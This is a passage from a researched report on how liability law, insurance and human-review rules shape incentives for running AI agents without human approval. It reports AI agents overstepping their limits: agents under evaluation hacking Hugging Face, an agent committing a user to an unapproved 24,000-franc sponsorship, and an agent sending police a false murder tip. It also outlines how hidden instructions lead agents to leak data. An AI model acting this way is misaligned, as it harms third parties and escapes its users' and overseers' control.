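A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose that a year of unreviewed work carries a 2% chance of doing $10 million of harm, and that review costs $50,000 a year and halves the chance. Review prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth having. Under strict liability, an established firm and a start-up face these yearly costs:

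| | Firm with $20 million | Firm with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| With review | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Without review | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The established firm keeps its reviewers. The start-up operates without them because it can't lose more than the $1 million it has. This gives the start-up a cost advantage of $130,000 a year, but it causes twice as much expected harm. Without liability, both firms would drop the review and neither would have an advantage. Liability alone can therefore help a thinly capitalised autonomous entrant compete against a careful established firm.

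Negligence gives firms with few assets a stronger incentive to review their work than strict liability does. Under negligence, a firm that reviews its work owes nothing, so review is worthwhile once the expected liability it avoids, 2% of the firm's assets, exceeds the $50,000 cost. That happens at $2.5 million in assets. Under strict liability, review only halves the expected liability, so the firm needs $5 million in assets before the saving covers the cost. Lawmakers who choose strict liability to limit risky activity may therefore get less care from the smallest firms.

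Autonomous entrants are likely to be poor in this sense. They can rent computing power and employ hardly anyone, so they may own little that a court could seize. Rich firms can also make themselves judgment-proof by moving risky work into a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, but victims can't rely on this.

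Victims can also sue a richer company further up the supply chain. Families suing Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, also named Google as a defendant. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Another remedy is compulsory insurance, under which an insurer would pay claims against the small firm.

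### European law on defective software

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Any company that develops a system, sells it under its own name or builds it for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer can't exclude its liability through a contract with them.

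Several provisions deal with problems typical of AI. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by a missing safety update, while it controls the software. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions.

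However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a good deal for AI that fails in ways no test predicted. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it.

The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for professional data or property used exclusively for professional purposes. Companies can't claim for their own losses. Purely financial losses are also excluded, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises, so someone whose AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice has no claim under the directive. The directive therefore raises λ for vehicles and for medical software,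 where a faulty diagnostic tool can injure a patient. It barely changes λ for purchasing, lending, pricing or trading, where much of the competition from autonomous AI takes place.

Enforcement will also start unevenly, because a directive needs national legislation before people can generally use it against a company. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs by late summer. Austria's government still had no bill in parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

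A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including some for financial loss where national law allows them. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases made courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

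### American law and the excuse of autonomy

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). They may still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It prevents a company from lowering its λ merely by removing people from its decisions, but victims must still prove the rest of their case.

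Courts have been unsympathetic to similar arguments. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A federal judge in California has applied agency law, which governs when one party answers for another's acts, to automated screening of job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its system. In 2024, the judge let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because its software allegedly helped decide whom to reject rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a supplier takes on more liability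 as its customers let it make more of the decision.

Product liability has been harder to apply, because American courts often treat software as information rather than a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. A federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss her product-liability claims about the app's design. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, doubt that the ruling will extend to purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue in that case. American courts also usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence, so commercial AI benefits from much the same liability gap as in Europe.

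The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI may produce a clearer precedent. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a lawsuit over the agents' attacks and a warning from Anthropic that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that American tort law already has a suitable category in strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Kahn notes that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The second effect could arise because a supplier that has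 to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to do the work itself.

### Contracts that pass the loss on

Suppliers commonly limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms, for example, capped it at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid over the previous year. If an agent bought under such terms causes a $10,000 loss, the customer bears nearly all of it.

Such a cap can raise or lower the λ of the firm that runs the agent. A stranger harmed by the agent hasn't signed anything and can still sue the firm, which then can't recover the money from its supplier. This gives the firm a strong reason to check the agent's work. If the firm makes its own customers sign a similar disclaimer, λ falls again because the customers bear the losses.

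Banks are taking the same position. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details, ActuIA reports. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank also blocks outside agents from customer accounts. Blocking them means the bank doesn't have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault.

### Two proposals for tracing responsibility

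When an agent takes 50 steps between an instruction and an accident, a court has to decide whose mistake it was. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes answering this from the agent's log, one step at a time. The court would find the harmful step and ask four questions about it:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
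4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as spending a lot of money, without asking for confirmation?

Yao applies this to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he never approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and isn't generally responsible for the contractor's methods. Liability would tend to fall on the company that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, though he would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority. If an agent abandons its user's goal altogether, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

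This would give suppliers a good reason to build in approvals. But a business that gives only broad instructions could end up less exposed to liability than one that controls each step, which would wrongly reward customers for supervising less. Yao's provision on blanket authority reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

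Mukherjee and Chang look at how people designed the system rather than what the user authorised. They would treat an AI's objective as evidence of its makers' intent, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. A causal diagram would help a court divide responsibility among the developer, the company that adapted the system, the company that deployed it and the user. For instance, if the system had logged an action as risky, its developer could not plausibly call the harm unforeseeable.

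Companies might respond by recording fewer warnings. Yao would address the same temptation by treating missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and letting courts shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logs. Both proposals would raise the share of victims who win their cases. Neither would help victims collect from a bankrupt defendant, so Yao also recommends compulsory insurance or compensation funds.

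### Damages for near-catastrophes

Victims cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible or leaves no functioning court. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, when their AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The company would pay for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for the risk it took of causing harm for which damages could not be collected.

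Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose too that the fault that could cause the disaster has a 10% chance of first causing a $1 million accident. A court would add $100 million ÷ 0.1, or $1 billion, to the damages for the small accident. Because that accident has a 10% chance of happening, the company's expected extra charge is $100 million, equal to the risk it imposes. The company would then pay for any review that reduced the expected loss by more than the review cost.

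The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance of disaster were one in a million, the right award would be $10 million rather than $1 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. In American law, punitive damages also normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual harm would be constitutional. The award in this example is 1,000 times the harm. Because a company might not have $1 billion to pay it, Weil combines the proposal with compulsory insurance.

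The method fails if no suitable accident comes first, and a near miss may do too little damage for anyone to sue. Kahn describes two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In one, an AI agent tried to complete US visa applications, and in the other, an AI agent sent police a false tip about a murder. The applications were incomplete and the police system flagged the tip as spam, so there was hardly any loss to compensate. Anthropic found these incidents only by going back through its logs, and heavy punitive damages might discourage other companies from checking theirs.

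### What directors, advisers and trustees may delegate

Fiduciary duties protect people whose money or affairs someone else manages, whereas liability protects outsiders. A fiduciary, such as a company director or a trustee, has to act loyally and with care for the people they serve.

Delaware, where most large American companies register, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI can't sit on the board. Directors may delegate daily management and rely in good faith on company records and carefully chosen experts, but they may not give up ultimate responsibility for directing the business. A board could meet four times a year, read an AI's reports and let the AI run the treasury in between, which would be level 4 in the accounts-payable example.

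Directors also have to monitor the company, but the standard is low. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, they are liable if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. A company that depends on autonomous AI would probably need to report the AI's failures to its board regularly, but it would not need a person to approve each action.

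Investment advisers in the United States owe their clients a fiduciary duty even when software gives the advice. Wealthfront, an automated adviser, told clients that it monitored their accounts for a type of trade that can cancel a tax benefit. The SEC found in 2018 that Wealthfront hadn't done so for more than three years, and that such trades occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using its tax strategy. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which is small compared with the cost of having people check every account.

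Trustees once had to make investment decisions themselves. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most American states have adopted, lets them delegate if they choose the agent carefully, set the terms and periodically review the agent's performance. A trustee who does this isn't liable for the agent's decisions. To protect beneficiaries, the act makes the agent owe the trust a duty of care. Software can't owe a duty, so if a trustee delegated to it, beneficiaries would need a claim against its supplier, whose contract may limit that claim.

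### When fiduciary duty favours autonomy

These duties can also push firms to remove people. A prudent trustee avoids unnecessary costs. If a $50 million trust pays 0.5% a year for management with human approval, and an autonomous service with equally good results charges 0.2%, the approval costs the beneficiaries $150,000 a year. The trustee would need a reason to pay this, such as protection against rare losses. In *Tibble v. Edison* (2015), employees complained that their pension plan offered expensive versions of funds available more cheaply. The US Supreme Court confirmed that trustees must keep monitoring investments and remove imprudent ones.

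Negligence law can also favour autonomous systems once they become safer. In 1932, Judge Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried radios. Mukherjee and Chang cite the case to argue that developers must use the safety tools they have. By the same reasoning, a hospital could be negligent for letting doctors overrule a diagnostic system that is demonstrably more accurate than they are.

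Company directors have more freedom than trustees, because American courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision made in good faith. A board can defend requiring human approval of an AI's decisions as protection against lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation. The requirement would be harder to defend if it exists mainly to preserve managers' authority.

Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, not to everyone the company might harm. If a firm bears too little of the loss for review to save it money, a loyal board has a financial reason to drop review. Fiduciary duty therefore tends to reinforce the incentive λ already gives. But if the law requires review, directors may not knowingly have the company break that law, even when doing so is profitable.

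### Harm that liability does not reach

Some losses are spread too thinly for anyone to claim. If an AI overcharges a million customers by $2 each, it takes $2 million, but no customer is likely to hire a lawyer to recover $2. Customers can combine their claims in a class action, unless they have agreed to individual arbitration. For other widespread losses, they have no claim. The pricing algorithms that Brown and MacKay studied raised prices without an agreement between the shops, and high prices alone are not usually illegal.

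Other harm is hard to trace. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, according to reports cited by Porcaro, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A smaller victim might never have found out whom to sue. Harm is even harder to trace when agents from several companies interact, because each may have behaved acceptably on its own. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that when nobody owns an agent, there is no defendant.

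The largest losses exceed what any company could pay. A firm worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, however strict the law or strong the evidence. Its owners lose no more than if the damage had stopped at $500 billion, so liability gives them no financial reason to prevent the rest.

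## Insurance: premiums, exclusions and what can be insured

A firm that runs AI without human approval may pay nothing for its errors in most years and $10 million in a bad one. Insurance replaces this risk with a known yearly cost. In an earlier example, unreviewed work carried a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. An insurer with thousands of such customers would pay out about $200,000 a year for each, and might charge each $260,000 to also cover its expenses and the capital it must hold in reserve.

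Human review cost $50,000 a year in that example and halved the chance of a loss, so an insurer that recognised this could charge $130,000 less for reviewed work. That discount then replaces most of λ*e* in the cost comparison, and the firm keeps its reviewers. If the premium is the same either way, the firm saves $50,000 by dropping them and the insurer pays for the extra accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard.

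An insurer therefore needs to limit moral hazard, for example through deductibles, inspections or conditions on cover. It also has to estimate how often losses occur, and losses at different customers must be mostly independent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the largest possible loss must be limited, customers must be able to afford the premium, and losses must be accidental. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2025 assessment found that generative AI fails outright on the criteria for loss frequency, maximum loss and what insurers can find out about their customers. Insurers often can't tell which models a customer runs or whether the controls it describes exist.

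Public records are little help in estimating how often a purchasing agent makes an error such as paying the wrong supplier, because most recorded cases involve other kinds of harm. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, summarises a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or the training of models. Of 713 recorded incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes.

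Insurers can cover a risk even when data are scarce. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that early nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. But reactors changed slowly, whereas the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every few months, so last year's claims involve much weaker systems.

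### Pricing one task at a time

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes insuring a single monitored task that an AI performs in a defined role for a particular customer. The role fixes the kind of task and the AI's permissions, so the insurer can compare each task's log with earlier ones. The customer matters because deleting a file may be harmless in a test folder but ruinous at a bank.

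Software scores each action in the log by how hard it is to reverse, how far the damage could spread, how uncertain the AI was, when in the task it acted and how clearly the log would prove that it caused a loss. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so merely reading a file scores zero. The scores give a probability of loss, from which the insurer works out the expected claim after the deductible and up to the policy's limit. The premium is

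*P* = (1 + *a*)*E* + *bT*

where *E* is the expected claim, *T* is the average claim in the worst 5% of cases, and *a* and *b* are the insurer's mark-ups.

In one worked example, an agent repairs code and then rewrites records in a live database. The estimated chance of a loss is about 6% until the agent touches the database, then rises to 23%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,300. The insurer charges the expected loss plus 5%, 30% of the average loss in those worst cases, and $50 for administration. The premium comes to $12,324, and nearly half of it is the charge for the worst cases.

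Few firms would pay 42% of the amount at stake, so preventing the loss matters more than insuring it. Under the proposal, the system stops for human review only when the expected reduction in claims exceeds the cost of the review. Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs $80 at a software company. In this case, the review would pay for itself if it cut the expected loss by 1.2%. The rule is the earlier cost comparison with avoided claims in place of λ*e*, so the system still would not stop to review harm that nobody can claim for.

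Xu and colleagues first tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks. When every user of an AI product paid the same premium, the average error was $17,700 a task. Pricing by customer, task and log cut that error to $569. Under the single premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would leave, and the premium would rise for those who stayed.

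They then applied the review rule to logs of 1,000 real coding tasks.

| When the system intervenes | Tasks affected | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | About $11,000 |
| Whenever the AI uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| When a panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| When the avoided claim exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

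The last rule cut the tail loss by 72%. Better pricing alone left it unchanged, because a premium only changes who pays.

These results are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of the savings. The risk score tracked the true risk almost perfectly in the simulation, but on 5,000 real coding tasks it ranked a failure above a success only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 72% figure is based on real actions, but Xu and colleagues assigned the dollar losses by rule and assumed that each intervention removes a set share of the expected loss. Real reviewers might remove much less, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

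Premiums may also have to be higher than in the worked example. With the 30% tail mark-up, they covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. A 100% mark-up raised this to 79.8%, but only about half of the simulated tasks were then worth insuring without intervention. Choosing the best intervention for each task raised the share worth insuring to 67.5%, so some tasks are insurable only if a person or a system can stop them.

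### Defined roles and general-purpose agents

Xu and colleagues hold that a general-purpose agent is not insurable as such. To price reliably, an insurer needs records of past tasks roughly in proportion to the number of features in a log. If a role allows at most 50 actions and the insurer records ten features of each, the log has at most 500 features. An unrestricted agent might book a flight or borrow money, so the insurer can't verify any limit on the number of features.

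The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, but doesn't prove that an insurer with less must fail. The contractual argument is stronger. An insurer could reduce everything a general agent does to a short list of features, but the customer would not know which activities the premium covered, and a claims adjuster could not defend the price. Insurers do cover company directors, whose work is about as open-ended as any, but they have decades of claims to learn from, and directors don't all start making the same mistake at the same time.

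A defined role with fixed permissions is close to the definition of a bounded AI service, so this kind of insurance favours such services. In the accounts payable example, software at level 2 pays routine invoices below a limit and produces thousands of similar logs, while software at level 4 also borrows and invests, which produces few. A firm at level 4 might have to set aside its own money instead of buying insurance. At an 8% cost of capital, a reserve of $10 million costs $800,000 a year, about three times the $260,000 premium.

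Narrow permissions can also remove a risk. Hidden instructions can make an agent leak private data if it holds that data, reads untrusted material and can send messages outside the company. Taking away any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of leak. Leung and colleagues argue that agents with all three need better controls before they need insurance.

But the same insurance makes autonomy within a narrow role cheaper. At $80 a review, having a person approve all 1,000 coding tasks costs $80,000, while reviewing only 188 costs about $15,000. The firm saves about $65 a task, which it can put towards the premium. Its human-directed rival can buy the same policy if it limits approvals to consequential actions, but not if its customers or managers insist on approving everything. An insurer may also accept a trial run on a copy of the database instead of a human review, because it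 has a reason to reward whatever prevents claims most cheaply.

### One faulty update, thousands of claims

Insurers can charge close to the average loss because customers usually have large losses in different years. But firms that rent the same AI model may all have large losses in the same year. Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers account for over 80% of business deployments of foundation models.

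Xu and colleagues show what this does to an insurer. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a shared failure, μ₀ the average claim per customer in an ordinary year and μ₁ the average after a shared failure. If *N* customers' claims are otherwise independent, with variance σ², the variance of the average claim is

σ²/*N* + *q*(1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The first term shrinks as the insurer adds customers. The second doesn't contain *N*, so it stays the same however many there are.

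For example, suppose the average claim is $1,000 in an ordinary year and $100,000 after a faulty update, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. Individual claims vary around these averages with a standard deviation of $10,000.

| Customers | Standard deviation of the average claim, no shared failures | With shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $9,901 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $9,851 |
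| 1,000,000 | $10 | $9,850 |

The expected claim is $1,990 a year. An insurer that collected only this from 10,000 customers would have $19.9 million to pay $1 billion of claims, and with ten times as many customers the shortfall would be ten times as large. To survive, the insurer needs about $98,000 of capital per customer. At 8% a year, this capital adds $7,840 to the premium, bringing it to nearly five times the expected claim.

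Insurers can cap what they pay for shared failures or pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by a fault in a supplier's model, because insurers can't yet price them. The firm that uses the model would then bear those losses itself.

Firms can also make a shared failure less expensive. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how a miscalibrated vision system on a production line could pass a whole defective batch before any human noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims. Firms would catch some of these faults if they tried each update on a small part of the work first, or had people approve the larger actions. If such precautions halved the average claim after a faulty update, the part of the standard deviation that extra customers can't reduce would also roughly halve, to about $4,900.

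### The market in 2026

Insurers wrote most current business policies without AI in mind. Many neither include nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent coverage.

| Type of cover | Treatment of AI | How widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Silent coverage in older policies | No mention, so a claim may end in a dispute | Over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 |
| Standard exclusions for general liability policies | No cover for specified harm "arising out of" generative AI | On offer since January 2026; number of policies unknown |
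| Specialist AI policies | Cover for named failures, such as false output or falling accuracy | A small number of insurers, with limits of up to $25–50 million |
| Cyber policies | Usually cover a security breach that involves AI | Insurers mostly clarifying the wording, with some exclusions under discussion |

The standard exclusions come from ISO, whose forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. The AI exclusions are optional, and according to Hinton, RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted them. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. These figures don't measure how many policies exclude AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that this will become clear only as customers renew.

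ISO's exclusions concern injury, property damage and harms such as defamation in advertising. They make little difference to cover when a purchasing agent wastes money, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses anyway. The insurer Berkley has a more relevant exclusion, which removes cover for almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors, professionals and fiduciaries. As Insurance Journal describes them, neither ISO's exclusions nor Berkley's make an exception for work that a person has approved. A human-directed firm could therefore lose its cover just as its autonomous rival could.

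Specialist policies take more account of how careful a company is. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* notes that Armilla, a new specialist insurer, requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality. But the coverage limits available are low for the largest companies. CSIS puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves.

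Cyber insurance policies usually require a security event such as unauthorised access, which makes it hard to define when they cover losses caused by an AI agent. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses. If the agent exploits one of them and exposes customers' data, there may be no attacker and no unauthorised access at the start. Some insurers are considering exclusions for failures that hit many firms at once, or for cases where an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. The second exclusion would remove cover for much of the risk that distinguishes autonomous AI from human-directed AI.

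Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about whether AI risks can be insured are exaggerated, and expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. They value the cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion in the United States alone, though Claims Journal cites an estimate of nearly $15 billion for the whole world. Still, Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses.

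### When an exclusion changes a firm's behaviour

An exclusion returns the risk to the firm, which should make review more attractive, but only if the firm notices the exclusion and has enough assets to lose. The table uses the same example, in which a $50,000 review prevents $100,000 of expected loss, with silent coverage assumed to pay everything above a $100,000 deductible.

| Firm | What it expects to save by reviewing | Does it review? |
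|---|---|---|
| $20 million in assets, silent coverage | $1,000 | No |
| $20 million in assets, an exclusion it hasn't noticed | $1,000 | No |
| $20 million in assets, an exclusion it knows about | $100,000 | Yes |
| $1 million in assets, an exclusion it knows about | $10,000 | No |
| $1 million in assets, compulsory cover with a discount for review | $100,000 or more | Yes |

Many firms may be in the second row. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their cover. The law firm Fenwick notes that insurers can reduce cover by revising forms and narrowing definitions, without adding a conspicuous AI exclusion. A firm that hasn't checked its cover discovers the change when its claim fails, too late to affect how it used the AI.

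CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Customers routinely refuse uninsured suppliers, which could stop even a firm with no assets to lose. In 2012, the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance. But ports demanded proof of that insurance, whereas a company hiring an AI-run supplier would have to ask specifically about AI exclusions, and consumers almost never ask. Where nobody asks, exclusions mainly restrain firms with assets to protect, which gives poorly funded autonomous firms a further advantage.

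### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can make an industry safer if insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Trout (2025) calls this a net regulatory effect in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the new specialist insurers, and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

Malpractice insurers helped to make anaesthesia safer in the United States by pooling confidential claims with the anaesthetists' professional society to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid premiums 15 to 25% lower, and patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment arrived in the same period, so the insurers' work doesn't explain the whole fall. Property insurers also helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894,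 and its safety standards for electrical equipment later became law.

Cyber insurance has a weaker record. Trout and colleagues describe insurers that kept claims data to themselves and competed for customers by requiring little of them. The researchers think stricter requirements could have spread basic protections, such as a second login step, before ransomware losses drove premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021. An AI insurer that required human review would be similarly tempted to relax its terms if a competitor didn't require it.

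Trout opposes a broad, shallow mandate that would make AI developers insure against routine losses. Customers and courts already punish many small failures, so insurance would add less in those cases, and it would still create moral hazard. Trout prefers a narrow, deep mandate under which a few leading developers would insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The cover would come from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. A pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, would not satisfy the mandate because the company would still bear the risk.

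Nuclear power offers a precedent for mutual insurance among AI developers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual insurer that charged lower premiums for good results. Serious incidents declined sharply. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to insist on care. But AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators do, and may resist letting rivals inspect their systems. A mutual with only a few members also can't spread a trillion-dollar loss. Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the cover at that scale.

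A narrow insurance mandate would do little about the smaller firms that run AI on other people's behalf. A start-up with $1 million in assets, for example, would keep its cost advantage over a careful rival. Requiring these firms to carry insurance could remove that advantage, but only if insurers checked whether people were really reviewing the AI's work.

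## Rules that require a human decision-maker

A government can also require human review instead of making firms pay more for harm. In the worked example, review costs $25 a task, and a firm that bears a tenth of the loss gains $15 by dropping it. If the law requires every firm to review, none can undercut the others by skipping it. Every firm also has to wait for a reviewer, so customers have less reason to switch to a faster rival. Compared with a market of autonomous firms, firms' net costs rise by $15 a task, and other people avoid $90 of expected harm.

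A mandate puts competing firms on equal terms only in what it specifies. If the law requires a reviewer but not a careful one, firms will compete to spend as little as possible on reviewing. At $40 an hour, $20 pays for half an hour of a reviewer's time, while a three-second click to approve costs about three cents. A firm whose reviewers only click recovers nearly all of the $15.

Existing rules differ a good deal in what they ask of the person.

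| Kind of rule | Example | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight duty | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Be able to understand, overrule and stop a high-risk system |
| Right against automated decisions | Article 22 of the GDPR | Take part in decisions that seriously affect someone |
| Reserved decision | California's law on medical necessity | Make every refusal |
| Professional licence | American engineering licences | Supervise the work before signing it |
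| Minimum crew | Two pilots in an airliner | Be on board for the whole flight |

### Oversight of high-risk AI in Europe

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, overrule results and stop them safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

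These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected.

The new deadlines favour systems that reach the market early. A system on sale by the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier could therefore launch an autonomous hiring system in November 2027 and avoid costs that a rival launching the following January would pay. Suppliers often replace the underlying model, so the advantage may be brief if that counts as a significant change.

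The Act also requires less of firms that use AI than of firms that supply it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that suppliers must build in oversight measures and explain them, but customers have no clear duty to put them into practice. Customers must still assign oversight to trained people with the necessary authority, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. Article 14 can make AI more expensive for every customer without giving an advantage to those who check its work, just as a supplier's surcharge can under product liability.

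### Rights against automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could employ someone to approve everything the software proposes.

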